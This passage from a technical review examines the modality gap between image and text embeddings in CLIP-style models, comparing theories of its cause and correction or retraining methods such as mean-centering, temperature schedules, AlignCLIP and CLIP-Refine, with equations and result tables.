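The last term is a penalty on large weights, as in the 2023 proof. Text embeddings hardly vary along the gap, so the penalty can shrink the model's weights in that direction with almost no increase in training error. A captioner isn't linear, but an experiment in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* supports the same idea. When Zhang and colleagues removed the noise along the gap direction but kept it in all the others, CIDEr fell from 87.6 to 22.8. Noise therefore makes the captioner less sensitive to the constant offset as well as to the pair-specific part.

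Mean-centering therefore has less left to correct, and the three papers report different results on whether it still helps. In the 2024 experiments, combining it with noise raised CIDEr by 5.7 points over noise alone. Nukrai and colleagues found that correcting the offset at test time helped only when the noise variance was below 0.01. When Gu and colleagues shifted the text embeddings by the difference between the means, CIDEr fell from 94.4 to 92.8. The captioners and noise levels differ, so these results don't strictly contradict one another. But even in the 2024 setup, the advantage nearly vanished after fine-tuning on 1% of COCO's image-caption pairs, with CIDEr at 96.3 for noise alone and 96.4 for noise with mean-centering.

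The pair-specific part is also less random than the method assumes, because it varies more in some directions than in others. If it were spread equally over all 512 dimensions, the cosines between the remainders of different pairs would have a standard deviation of about 0.04, but Zhang and colleagues measured 0.10. Gu and colleagues found that noise shaped to match this variation, estimated from a separate set of images and captions, could improve CLOSE further, although the gain depended on where that set came from.

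### Fine-tuning to remove what mean-centering leaves

In some models, fine-tuning on text alone can change the embeddings themselves. *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025) fine-tunes Qwen2-VL, a generative model, on text so that it produces embeddings for video search. As training narrowed the gap between video and caption embeddings, search improved. The training loss fell at the same time, so the smaller gap may not have caused the improvement.

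Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Compromise*, argue that corrections applied after training mostly remove the offset between the modalities and leave other differences in place. They measure the offset as the distance between the modalities' centroids. Their measure of the other differences, the distribution gap, is one minus the average cosine similarity between matching pairs, computed after subtracting each modality's centroid and rescaling the embeddings to length one.

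Mean-centering cut the distance between CLIP's centroids from 0.686 to 0.020, but the distribution gap stayed at 0.685. The distribution gap is measured after subtracting the centroids, so mean-centering can't change it much. Better evidence comes from captioning, where mean-centering raised the CIDEr score of a captioner trained on text embeddings only from 21.0 to 22.7 (the paper's figures, converted to the scale used above).

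To reduce both quantities, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 3.3 million image-caption pairs from the web. Their loss mixes two parts. One is CLIP's usual loss with the similarities of wrong pairs scaled down by up to 5%, which weakens the force that keeps images and texts apart. The other compares each caption's own image with other captions, instead of with other images:

$$-\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(y_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

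A matching term does the same for each image. This loss can't be low while the gap is large. In the CLIP model that Gu and colleagues used, the average cosine similarity was 0.26 between an image and its own caption, and 0.35 between two unrelated captions. Training has to make the first similarity higher than the second, which moves each image embedding in among the text embeddings.

A setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 controls the weight of this second part. It stays at 0 for the first three epochs (passes through the data), rises to its target over the next five, and stays there for two more. The table compares some of the results. Clustering means sorting a mixed pool of images and class names into 200 groups. A score of 1 is a perfect match with the true classes, and a score of about 0 is chance.

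| Model | Distribution gap | CIDEr | Clustering | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.685 | 21.0 | 0.318 | 62.6% |
| Mean-centering | 0.685 | 22.7 | 0.306 | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuned, $\alpha=0.05$ | 0.554 | 25.4 | 0.385 | 57.8% |
| Fine-tuned, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.441 | 33.0 | 0.516 | 54.9% |
| Fine-tuned, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.392 | 35.6 | 0.492 | 52.6% |

Captions and clustering improved, but ImageNet accuracy fell by up to ten points. The gradual schedule made a large difference. Fixing $\alpha$ at 0.5 from the start gave almost the same average cosine distance between matching pairs, but ImageNet accuracy was 49.8% and the clustering score was only 0.362. Models with nearly equal gaps can therefore differ greatly in quality.

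Liu and colleagues call the distribution gap a near-perfect predictor of caption quality because it explains 98.6% of the variation in CIDEr, but that figure comes from only a handful of versions of their own model. Their comparison also includes four other retrained models. All four had a smaller distribution gap than the original CLIP, but three produced worse captions. Liu and colleagues attribute two of these failures to degraded embeddings. The third model, CS-Aligner, scored only 17.4 on CIDEr even though its ImageNet accuracy had fallen only slightly, to 61.4%.

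Their comparison also leaves out noise injection. In the 2024 experiments, noise injection alone raised a captioner's score from 13.0 to 87.6 without changing CLIP, so CLIP's classification accuracy stayed the same. The best fine-tuned model in their comparison reached only 35.6, although the two papers trained their captioners differently, so the scores are hard to compare directly.

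## The dispute over the gap's causes, 2023 to 2026

Liang and colleagues attributed the gap to random initialisation, which puts the two encoders' embeddings in separate cones, and to training at a low temperature, which keeps them apart. Researchers have since blamed incomplete captions, the contrastive loss itself, how the temperature changes during training, and embeddings that fill only part of the space. Most of these accounts rely on the same property of the loss, which a short calculation shows.

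### Why the loss allows a gap

Suppose every image embedding has the same component along some direction $v$, and every text embedding has the opposite component. Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, base their analysis on this arrangement:

$$x_i=\sqrt{1-a^2}\,u_i+a\,v,\qquad y_j=\sqrt{1-a^2}\,u'_j-a\,v.$$

Here $u_i$ and $u'_j$ are vectors of length one that carry the content of image $i$ and text $j$, $v$ is a vector of length one at right angles to all of them, and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. The constant offset between the modalities has length $2a$. The similarity of any image and any text is

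$$x_i\cdot y_j=(1-a^2)\,(u_i\cdot u'_j)-a^2.$$

The final $-a^2$ term is the same for every pair, so it cancels when the loss turns similarities into probabilities. The factor $1-a^2$ shrinks all the differences between similarities, as a higher temperature does. A model with a gap and temperature $\tau$ therefore gives the same probabilities as a model with no gap and temperature $\tau/(1-a^2)$.

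For an offset as long as CLIP's gap vector, 0.82, $a$ is 0.41 and $1-a^2$ is about 0.83. Closing that gap and raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.012 would leave the loss unchanged. So as long as the temperature can adjust, the loss favors neither opening nor closing such a gap. This holds only roughly for real embeddings, because the offset varies from pair to pair. The calculation doesn't explain what moves the modalities apart during training or what stops them from coming together, and the accounts differ on both.

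### Captions that leave things out

*Two Effects, One Trigger* attributes the gap to an information imbalance between images and captions. For example, a photograph of a dog on a beach may have the caption "my dog Max". The image encoder can't predict which details the caption mentions, so it can't place the image exactly where the text encoder will place the caption. This limits how similar matching pairs can become. Once training reaches that limit, the loss can fall further only if wrong pairs become less similar. Every wrong pair in the loss consists of an image and a text, so pushing them apart pushes images away from texts.

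The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits that vary in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. A full caption includes the digit and all five attributes, as in "yellow-swelling-thickening-9-large-fracture". They trained small CLIP models on the same images with captions that always included the digit but only one to five of the attributes. The gap was smaller when the captions included more attributes. With full captions, training closed the gap even though it was large at the start, which is hard to explain if the initial cones are the main cause. Accuracy also rose with fuller captions.

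Shortening the captions to one attribute each also means that many captions fit many images. If all attribute values are equally common, another caption in the batch has the right digit one time in ten, and then a matching attribute about 40% of the time. In a batch of 128, about five wrong captions would fit an average image as well as its own does, compared with fewer than 0.1 when captions are complete. Incomplete captions therefore produce the same kind of mismatched pairs that Liang and colleagues put into their six-point simulation, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations, which may well be the same explanation in different words.

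To test this on real photographs, the researchers trained three CLIP models on CC12M, about 12 million image-caption pairs from the web. One model was trained on the full captions, one on captions with a continuous half removed, and one on captions with a continuous three quarters removed. The gap was again smaller when the captions were more complete. The photographs and the number of pairs stayed the same, so this is good evidence that caption content affects the gap. But even a full web caption describes only part of a photograph, so the experiment can't show whether captions that described everything in the photograph would close the gap in a CLIP model.

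Existing models trained on filtered data provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In a collection of models trained on pools of web data of various sizes, every method of filtering out poor pairs gave a smaller gap than no filtering. In the second-largest pool, for example, the distance between centroids on COCO was 0.898 without filtering and between 0.742 and 0.892 with it. But filtering also leaves fewer training pairs, and unfiltered models trained on smaller pools had smaller gaps (0.733 for the smallest pool), so some of the reduction may come from the amount of data.

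### Bias towards whatever captions usually mention

The second effect in the paper's title is a bias towards objects over attributes such as colour. The researchers measured it by comparing how much a shared object increases the similarity between two images with how much a shared attribute does. Most contrastive models had this bias, and it was smaller in models trained on more data.

The researchers attribute this to how likely a caption is to mention something that is visible in its image. Word frequency doesn't explain it, because attribute words appeared more often than object words in the captions of LAION-2B, a dataset of two billion image-text pairs. The researchers trained five models on the digits. Each model's captions always mentioned one factor, which differed between models, and one other factor chosen at random. Each model became biased towards the factor that its captions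 always mentioned, whether that was the digit or an attribute such as its colour. The bias was stronger in the image encoder, as expected if that encoder has to predict what the caption will include.

Knowing this didn't lead directly to a fix for attribute recognition. Existing models with less object bias weren't generally better at recognising attributes, but models that were better at recognising objects usually were.

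### A gap in place of a higher temperature

If five wrong captions fit an image as well as the right one, a model does best to spread the probability evenly over all six. The entropy of the logits (the similarities divided by the temperature) measures this spread. The more ambiguous the captions, the higher the entropy should be. A model can increase entropy by raising the temperature or, according to *Two Effects, One Trigger*, by changing its embeddings in a way that widens the gap.

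The researchers trained CLIP on the full CC12M captions and then fine-tuned it on the captions with three quarters cut out. They let the temperature change in one run and froze it in the other. Both runs reached a similar entropy, but the gap grew significantly more when the temperature was frozen. The formula $\tau/(1-a^2)$ suggests this would happen, because a model that can't change $\tau$ can still change $a$.

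The researchers suggest that the gap may be useful because embeddings, unlike the temperature, can adjust the uncertainty for each image separately. They don't claim a causal link, since the changes that raise the entropy may simply show up in measurements of the gap. A constant offset has the same effect on every image, so it couldn't adjust the uncertainty for individual images.

### Gap size and accuracy in 98 models

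The researchers tested whether a smaller gap goes with better performance. From 112 contrastive models in the open-source OpenCLIP collection, they removed fine-tuned versions, earlier checkpoints and models that barely worked, leaving 98. Models with larger gaps tended to do slightly better at finding COCO captions and classifying ImageNet photographs. However, model size and the amount of training data correlated with performance more strongly than the gap did.

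The researchers then compared only models trained on the same dataset, using five datasets and two tasks. A smaller gap went with better performance in seven of the ten comparisons when they measured the gap by comparing the distance between matching pairs to the distances within each modality, and in six when they used the ordinary distance between centroids. They conclude that the gap is "a problem worth fighting", but seven out of ten is close to what chance would give, and each comparison involved only 7 to 20 models. The few statistically significant results also conflict. Among models trained on the DataComp-1B dataset, those with larger gaps were clearly better at ImageNet.

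Another experiment compared the average image and text embeddings in each dimension. The averages were nearly the same in most dimensions and very different in a few. Two dimensions were enough to separate the modalities perfectly. When the researchers set the dimensions with the largest differences to zero, one after another, and rescaled the embeddings, the gap gradually closed. Performance dropped sharply at first and only partly recovered.

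They explain the drop with a small example. An image is at (8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3), its caption at (5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02) and a wrong caption at (5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45). The right caption has the higher cosine similarity to the image, 0.995 against 0.975. Without the first dimension, the wrong caption has the higher similarity, 0.917 against 0.822, because the large first number no longer outweighs the differences in the other dimensions.

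In the idealised geometry above, removing the direction $v$ would not change any ranking. The sharp drop therefore shows that these dimensions hold more than a constant offset. Each varied a lot within one modality and hardly at all in the other. The researchers also ranked the neighbours of each class by similarity, once among images and once among texts, and measured how much the two rankings disagreed. For CLIP on ImageNet classes, the disagreement was about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for two random rankings. That is surprisingly high for a model that classifies well, but if it is right, no single shift could align the two modalities.

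### Two encoders for the same images

*It's Not a Modality Gap* tests whether a gap needs two modalities. The researchers replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, with the same design but different random weights, and trained the pair on 2,048 COCO photographs. They paired each photograph with itself, so the data had no information imbalance and no mismatched pairs. They also shifted the second encoder's embeddings at the start so the two sets overlapped.

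Training brought the loss to zero. The distance between the centroids rose from 0.00 to 0.06, and a linear classifier went from chance to perfect accuracy at telling the two sets apart, even on embeddings it hadn't seen. The researchers therefore propose the name "contrastive gap". But the gap in this experiment was small. The paper's formula squares the distance between centroids, so 0.06 would be a length of about 0.24, compared with 0.82 in CLIP.

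The number of embedding dimensions seems to affect the gap. When the researchers trained CLIP with three-dimensional embeddings on 1,000 real image-caption pairs, the gap closed. The embeddings started in separate cones, stretched into arcs, merged as rings and then spread over the whole sphere. With 512 dimensions, there are many more ways to match every pair correctly while keeping the image and caption embeddings apart. The researchers attribute the gap to this extra space and to a loss that leaves much of it empty. Their fix is a loss that spreads the embeddings out.

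In the idealised setup, the two encoders still started with different random weights, as in ordinary training. They therefore gave the same photograph unrelated embeddings, so the pairs were mismatched at first even though the data contained no mistakes. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) removed this initial mismatch by giving both encoders identical starting weights. They then trained the encoders separately on pairs of images of the same handwritten digit, with each image rotated, cropped and blurred with noise differently.

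At a temperature of 0.01, the sets separated immediately and ended 0.75 apart. The distance fell steadily at higher temperatures, reaching 0.07 at 0.09, and stayed about the same above that. A linear classifier could tell the sets apart perfectly at low temperatures and not at all at high ones. A large gap appeared even with one type of input, one design and the same starting weights, so a gap does not require differences in any of these.

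Mager and colleagues explain the role of temperature by looking at the loss as $\tau$ approaches zero. For image $i$ it becomes roughly

$$\mathcal{L}_i\approx\frac{\max_j\,(x_i\cdot y_j)-x_i\cdot y_i}{\tau}.$$

This loss is zero if the right text scores highest. If a wrong text is ahead by 0.02, the loss at a temperature of 0.01 is about 2. If the encoders can't correct that mistake, they can still reduce the loss by moving all the similarities closer together, which doesn't change the ranking. With a gap like CLIP's, the wrong text's lead shrinks to 83% of its original size and the loss falls to about 1.7.

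The argument explains why low temperatures favor a narrow range of similarities, but it explains less well why this should produce a gap. The encoders could also narrow the range without a gap, by putting images and texts together in one narrow cone. To explain the gap, Mager and colleagues add that the loss pulls the similarities of matching pairs towards 1 and those of other pairs towards 0, so the average ends up in between and the texts form a tight cluster at some distance from the image.

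### Why training closes the gap so slowly

Yaras and colleagues follow the gap through training. They keep the geometry from the start of this section and let gradient descent adjust the encoders, the offset $a$ and the temperature together. Once all pairs are matched correctly, sharper probabilities lower the loss. Training can sharpen them by closing the gap or by lowering the temperature, and the two changes are tied together:

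$$\frac{1}{\tau}=\frac{1}{\tau_0}\sqrt{\frac{a_0}{a}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{a^2-a_0^2}{4}\right),$$

where $a_0$ and $\tau_0$ are the starting values. As $a$ gets smaller, closing the gap further does less and less for the loss, because the factor $1-a^2$ is already near its maximum. The falling temperature does most of the work. It brings the loss close to zero, and then hardly any force remains to move the embeddings.

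Their first theorem turns this into a lower bound. After training time $t$, the gap is at least a constant times $1/(\log t)^2$, so increasing $t$ from 10,000 to 100 million reduces the bound only by a factor of four. The proof assumes that the starting temperature is low enough and that, throughout training, every image is more similar to its own caption than to any other by a fixed minimum. In a check on 2,048 COCO pairs, many of which were mismatched early on, the gap still shrank roughly in proportion to $1/(\log t)^2$ from the 100th to the 10,000th step.

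The theory gives a plausible reason why the gap closes slowly, but its relation between gap and temperature doesn't explain the size of CLIP's gap. CLIP's temperature fell from 0.07 to 0.01 during training. For those values, the formula gives a final $a$ of at most about 0.012 from any starting point, and so a constant offset of at most about 0.025, whereas CLIP's gap is 0.82. In the analysis, $a$ is a single number that training can change freely, while in CLIP the gap depends on millions of weights that also have other functions.

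A second theorem covers the start of training. If the content vectors $u_i$ and $u'_j$ point in random directions, the right caption has no advantage over the wrong ones. Shrinking all the differences then lowers the loss, so the gap grows. The guaranteed rate of growth is proportional to the starting offset, so an offset of exactly zero needn't grow. In 100 random initialisations of CLIP, the gap grew every time during the first ten steps, by about 0.15 on average.

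This account implies that keeping the temperature high should help close the gap, and it did. CLIP models trained from scratch on COCO ended with a gap of 0.294 with a learned temperature and 0.019 with the temperature fixed at 0.1. Mager and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned CLIP on COCO. The gap was 0.88 with a learned temperature and 0.02 when they gradually raised the temperature to 0.70. But the share of images for which the right caption ranked first fell from 75.8% to 49.7%, so the sharp probabilities at low temperatures are useful for retrieval.

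### Tight clusters and a constant offset

The idealised geometry assumes that the offset is the same for every pair and at right angles to everything else. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) try to prove that training produces such an offset.

The first theorem assumes that each modality's embeddings start within a small distance $\epsilon$ of their centroid, and that the centroids are much further apart than $\epsilon$. Under these conditions, the first steps of training mainly reduce how much each modality's embeddings vary along the gap.

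To see why, take the probabilities that each image assigns to the texts in the batch, and add up everything that text $i$ receives. Call this total $S_i$. Its average over all texts is 1. In a tight cluster, it differs from 1 by approximately

$$\frac{2\,g\cdot(y_i-\bar{y})}{\tau},$$

where $g$ is the gap vector and $\bar{y}$ the text centroid. A text that lies closer to the images than the other texts do gets a total above 1. The loss then pushes it away more strongly than it pulls it in. A text further away gets a total below 1 and moves closer. The texts end up level with one another, and the same happens to the images.

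The second theorem starts where the first leaves off. It assumes that along some direction all images have the same value and all texts have the same value, though the two values may differ. It also assumes that from then on every total is exactly 1, for images as well as texts. The pull and the push along this direction then cancel:

$$(\text{image value}-\text{text value})\times\frac{1-S_i}{2}=0.$$

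The offset no longer changes, while training aligns the pairs in all other directions. The offset ends up the same for every pair and perpendicular to the variation within each modality.

The assumptions about the start of training hold up reasonably well. In 50 random initialisations of CLIP, the embeddings of each modality lay much closer to each other than to those of the other modality. Chowers and colleagues also found that, in simulations with artificial embeddings, the totals approached 1 only later in training. This is less certain on web data, where one vague caption may fit many images.

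The second proof also lets the embeddings move freely through space, while CLIP rescales them to length one, which places them on a sphere. On the sphere, aligning the pairs and closing the gap aren't independent, because a smaller offset leaves more length for the content. The gap can therefore keep shrinking in the analysis by Yaras and colleagues, but it stays constant in the second proof. In a small simulation on the sphere, Chowers and colleagues still ended with a constant gap and almost no loss. At that point the two theories are practically indistinguishable, since a loss near zero would make any further closure extremely slow.

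Chowers and colleagues also argue against information imbalance, using a training set of two images with the same caption. They conclude that the loss is lowest only when all three embeddings coincide. Their formula for the loss doesn't support this. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances from the caption to the two images, the formula simplifies to

$$\log 2+\log\!\left(2\cosh\frac{d_1-d_2}{2}\right),$$

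which is lowest whenever $d_1=d_2$, however large the distances are. So in this example too, the loss allows a gap. The example also has no competing caption that could push the images away, and *Two Effects, One Trigger* relies on exactly that push.

### Embeddings that fill only part of the space

Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, ask where the embeddings would be if training reached the lowest possible loss with an unlimited number of pairs. They prove that if the encoders could place embeddings anywhere, each image's embedding would coincide with its caption's, and the pairs would spread evenly over the sphere. If each modality had to stay in a cone of fixed width, the two cones would still point the same way. They infer that neither the loss nor the cone effect causes the gap.

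Yi and colleagues attribute the gap to dimension collapse, in which a set of embeddings varies in fewer dimensions than the space has. In CLIP's COCO embeddings, the images and the texts each leave some dimensions unused, and the dimensions they use only partly overlap. For their proof, Yi and colleagues simplify this to two flat surfaces, one per modality, that pass through the centre of the sphere at an angle to each other. The lowest loss then leaves a gap equal to the smallest angle the surfaces can form.

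The theorem assumes that this smallest angle is above zero, so it shows how large the gap would be if something kept the surfaces apart, but not what keeps them apart. Chowers and colleagues offer counterexamples to the claim that dimension collapse causes the gap. In their simulations, embeddings that varied equally in all directions developed a gap, while embeddings that varied in only one dimension ended up fully aligned because the early steps of training spread them into the other dimensions.

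Yi and colleagues also derive a correction. If matching pairs agree in the dimensions the modalities share, keeping only those dimensions should align the pairs perfectly. On ImageNet, this reduced the angle between CLIP's centroids from 71.0 to 50.4 degrees, but accuracy fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.5%. Zeroing the dimensions with the largest differences reduced the angle only to 69.7 degrees, and accuracy fell to 49.5%. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to CLIP violating one of their assumptions, that images are related to one another in the same way as their captions.

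### Where the predictions conflict

Three conditions help distinguish the accounts: captions that describe everything in the image, no gap at initialization, and a higher temperature. The table shows what each account implies under each condition. The implications drawn from theorems hold only if the theorems' assumptions do.

| Account | Complete captions | No gap at the start | Higher temperature |
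|---|---|---|---|
| *Two Effects, One Trigger* | Gap closes | Gap appears if captions are incomplete | Smaller gap for the same entropy |
| *It's Not a Modality Gap* | Gap appears in many dimensions | Gap appears | No clear prediction |
| Yaras and colleagues | Gap closes very slowly | Even a tiny offset grows early on | Gap closes faster |
| Chowers and colleagues | Initial gap remains | Theorems don't apply | Initial gap remains |
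| Yi and colleagues | Depends on the shared dimensions | Same final gap as any other start | No effect |
| Mager and colleagues | Gap appears if ranking mistakes remain | Gap appears at low temperatures | Little or no gap |

The sharpest disagreement is over complete captions. The digit models started with a large gap that closed, while the paired image encoders started with no gap and developed one. That second gap was much smaller than CLIP's. A gap as large as CLIP's would have refuted information imbalance as the main cause, but the experiment mostly shows that a classifier can detect a slight separation. Both results are compatible with incomplete information causing most of a large gap and the loss leaving a small one regardless. Mager and colleagues' result fits this explanation too, because cropping and noise remove different information from the two versions of a digit.

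The digit models are a bigger problem for the idea that tight initial clusters lead to a lasting gap, because they began with separate clusters and the gap still closed. At least one assumption of the second theorem must have failed for these models, so tight clusters alone aren't enough to make the gap last.

A model can develop a modality gap during training even if it starts without one. This happened in Liang and colleagues' 2022 runs when the embeddings were rotated to remove the initial gap, and *Two Effects, One Trigger* also reports a gap in models that started without one. But the 2022 runs with normal initialization ended with a larger gap, and none of the later theories predicts how much larger it should be.

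The experiments agree best on temperature. Low temperatures went with large gaps in Liang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, in training from scratch on COCO and in the digit encoders with identical weights. This is hard to reconcile with Yi and colleagues' theorems, which give the same final gap at every temperature, unless temperature can be shown to change which dimensions each modality uses. An explanation based on ranking mistakes fits the results well. Incomplete captions, noisy pairs and untrained encoders all produce such mistakes. A low temperature increases the loss from them, and a gap reduces it. Once most of the mistakes are gone, the loss is too close to zero for training to close the gap again.

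No one yet knows how much each source of mistakes contributes in CLIP. The controlled experiments used datasets far smaller than CLIP's training set, ranging from handwritten digits and a few thousand photographs to COCO and CC12M. CLIP's much larger batches also contain many more captions that could fit the same image. This should make incomplete captions matter more, yet CLIP's gap is smaller than the one in Liang and colleagues' small COCO models.

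## Retraining models to shrink the gap, 2024 to 2026

Several groups have based training methods on their explanations of the gap. Each method changes the embeddings in several ways at once, so better scores in a model with a smaller gap don't show that the smaller gap caused them. A fair test needs a comparison model that had the same data and extra training but kept its gap. Few of the experiments were designed to include one, but several papers report results that come close to this comparison.

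### Spreading the embeddings out

To fill the embedding space that CLIP's loss leaves empty, *It's Not a Modality Gap* adds a term that pushes images away from one another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}=\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\big(-2\|x_j-x_k\|^2\big)\right)$$

The exponential is 1 for identical embeddings and only 0.018 for two at a right angle, so the term mainly separates close neighbours. The texts get the same term, and the loss uses the average of the two. A cross-modal version replaces $x_k$ with $y_k$ and leaves out matching pairs, which pushes images away from the wrong captions. An alignment term pulls each image towards its own caption:

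$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|x_j-y_j\|^2$$

The researchers fine-tuned a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) for nine epochs on COCO's 118,000 training images, using one caption per image. They also replaced its final layer with a randomly initialised one that outputs fewer dimensions. The table gives results for 128 dimensions and, as before, uses squared distances between centroids.

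| Loss | Centroid distance, COCO | Centroid distance, classification sets | Top-1 image search, COCO | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's loss | 0.66 | 0.71 | 27% | 13% |
| With uniformity and alignment | 0.08 | 0.53 | 25% | 14% |
| With the cross-modal term too | 0.14 | 0.59 | 27% | 15% |

On COCO, the gap nearly closed but retrieval didn't improve. Classification improved a little, though most of the gap remained on those datasets. The differences between the models are small, and all of them were badly weakened, since an intact CLIP reached 63.3% on ImageNet in Yi and colleagues' tests.

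The cross-modal term widened the gap slightly but improved average classification accuracy. With 32 dimensions, CLIP's loss and the full set of terms left almost the same gap on COCO (0.10 and 0.12), but classification was better with the full set. So the gain seems to come from spreading the embeddings out rather than closing the gap. Training with the uniformity terms but without the alignment term would test this more directly.

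The new terms also raised the score on SIMAT, a test of embedding arithmetic, from 36.0 to about 42. SIMAT adds the difference between two text embeddings to an image embedding and looks for the nearest image. A constant offset between the modalities cancels in that difference, so removing it can't explain the gain.

### One transformer for both modalities

Eslami and de Melo (2024), in *Mitigate the Gap*, suspect that encoders with separate weights learn very different functions, which send images and texts to different regions. Their SharedCLIP uses one transformer and one final layer for both modalities. AlignCLIP adds a loss that compares each image's caption with the other images in the batch:

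$$-\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(d_{ij}\,x_i\cdot x_j/\tau)}$$

The weight $d_{ij}$ is one minus the similarity of the two images' captions, as measured by a separately trained sentence encoder. It is small when the captions are alike, so the loss does little to separate those images.

They trained all three models from scratch on CC12M for 30 epochs, using ViT-B/16 and batches of 512 pairs. They measured alignment by the average cosine similarity within matching image-text pairs rather than the distance between centroids.

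| Model | Cosine of matching pairs, COCO | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Top-1 caption search, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.47 | 31.4% | 61.5% | 28.1% | 31.4% |
| SharedCLIP | 0.62 | 32.1% | 56.9% | 26.4% | 33.5% |
| AlignCLIP | 0.67 | 32.8% | 69.3% | 36.5% | 35.1% |

SharedCLIP, a useful control, accounts for three quarters of the improvement in alignment, but its accuracy fell on both CIFAR datasets. AlignCLIP then gained more than ten points on each with little further improvement in alignment. Caption search results fit the paper's explanation better, since they improved at both steps.

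AlignCLIP was also trained with the sentence encoder, which CLIP and SharedCLIP didn't use. Without the weights $d_{ij}$, its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 64.2%, so the weights account for about two thirds of the gain over CLIP. Linear classifiers trained only on image embeddings also improved, from 62.6% to 67.4% on CIFAR-100, so the image embeddings themselves must have become better. A control could use the same weights to separate images without pulling them towards their captions.

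### Higher temperatures and swapped coordinates

Yaras and colleagues think the falling temperature stops training from closing the gap, so several of their methods keep it high. These methods hold it constant, raise it on a schedule, slow its learning or change the formula that produces it. Another method randomly swaps individual coordinates between an image embedding and its caption's embedding before computing the loss, so that the two modalities can't occupy separate regions.

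CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder were trained from scratch on COCO for 100 epochs, three times per setting. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the image embeddings.

| Training | Gap | Image search | Caption search | CIFAR-10, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned temperature | 0.294 | 68.2 | 78.4 | 65.6 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 0.669 | 69.9 | 80.7 | 69.4 |
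| Fixed at 0.07 | 0.033 | 75.5 | 82.9 | 49.6 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 0.009 | 6.9 | 8.7 | 38.0 |
| Raised from 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.384 | 72.6 | 82.9 | 69.4 |
| Raised from 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.088 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 67.5 |
| Swapping in 1% of training | 0.095 | 69.4 | 79.4 | 64.3 |
| Swapping throughout | 0.028 | 47.2 | 53.2 | 39.7 |

The paper calls its search scores top-1 recall. They are far higher than AlignCLIP's on COCO, even though AlignCLIP was trained on about a hundred times as many images, so the paper's scores are best compared only with one another.

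Yaras and colleagues conclude that a smaller gap improves retrieval, but the temperature schedule also seems to matter in itself, perhaps because it changes how strongly training penalises the most similar wrong captions. The schedule ending at 0.05 fits their conclusion, since it gave the best scores and cut the gap by 70%. However, the schedule ending at 0.02 gave more than half of that improvement in scores with a larger gap than ordinary training. Two settings with gaps of about 0.09 differ by six points in both directions of search, and when the gap is near zero, scores range from good to very poor.

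The effect on classification is less clear. Zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 10% and 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. On MMVP-VLM, which requires matching two similar images with their descriptions, the schedule with the best search scores reached 13.1%, while ordinary training reached 14.3%.

### A short stage after pre-training

Retraining CLIP on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs is too expensive for most developers. *Post-pre-training for Modality Alignment in Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Yamaguchi et al., 2025) proposes CLIP-Refine, which adds a training stage between pre-training and any task-specific fine-tuning. This stage is meant to give image and text features the same distribution while keeping what the model has already learned.

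CLIP-Refine pulls an image embedding and its caption's embedding towards the same random reference vector $r$. For an embedding $x$ and a reference drawn independently of it, the average squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\|x-r\|^2=\|x-\bar r\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|r-\bar r\|^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the reference vectors. On average, then, this term pulls every embedding towards the same point. That shrinks the offset between the modalities, but it would also erase the differences between pairs if nothing opposed it.

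A second loss opposes the first through distillation, which trains a model to reproduce another model's outputs. The targets mix the original CLIP's matching probabilities with the correct pairings. Distillation, the new image-text pairs and the randomness of the references could each affect accuracy even if the gap stayed the same. The right control is a model trained in the same stage with the same data and distillation, but without the reference vectors. Results from the 2026 retests of CLIP-Refine and AlignCLIP are in "When closing the gap helps and when it harms, as tested in 2026".

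### Tasks about pairs and tasks about groups

*Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect of the gap depends on the task. Standard retrieval depends only on rankings, which a constant offset hardly changes, but clustering depends on distances. Suppose each class's images are shifted by $g/2$ from the class centroid and its texts by $-g/2$, where $g$ is the gap vector. If $g$ is at right angles to the content, every squared distance to the centroid grows by $\|g\|^2/4$, while the distances between class centroids stay the same. If the gap is large enough, a clustering algorithm will separate images from texts before it separates one class from another.

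The paper's derivation shifts both modalities by the same vector, which wouldn't create a gap, but its conclusion that a gap loosens the clusters still holds.

To close the gap, Grassucci and colleagues use the same alignment term as *It's Not a Modality Gap* and a different uniformity term. Theirs spreads out the midpoints $m_i=(x_i+y_i)/2$ of matching pairs:

$$\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\big(-2\|m_i-m_j\|^2\big)\right)$$

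This moves different pairs apart without separating an image from its own caption. The table compares these losses with CLIP's loss at a learned and at a fixed temperature. V-measure scores how well clusters match the true classes, from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Training | Gap | Top-1 retrieval | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Learned temperature | 0.47 | 74.6% | 13.0 |
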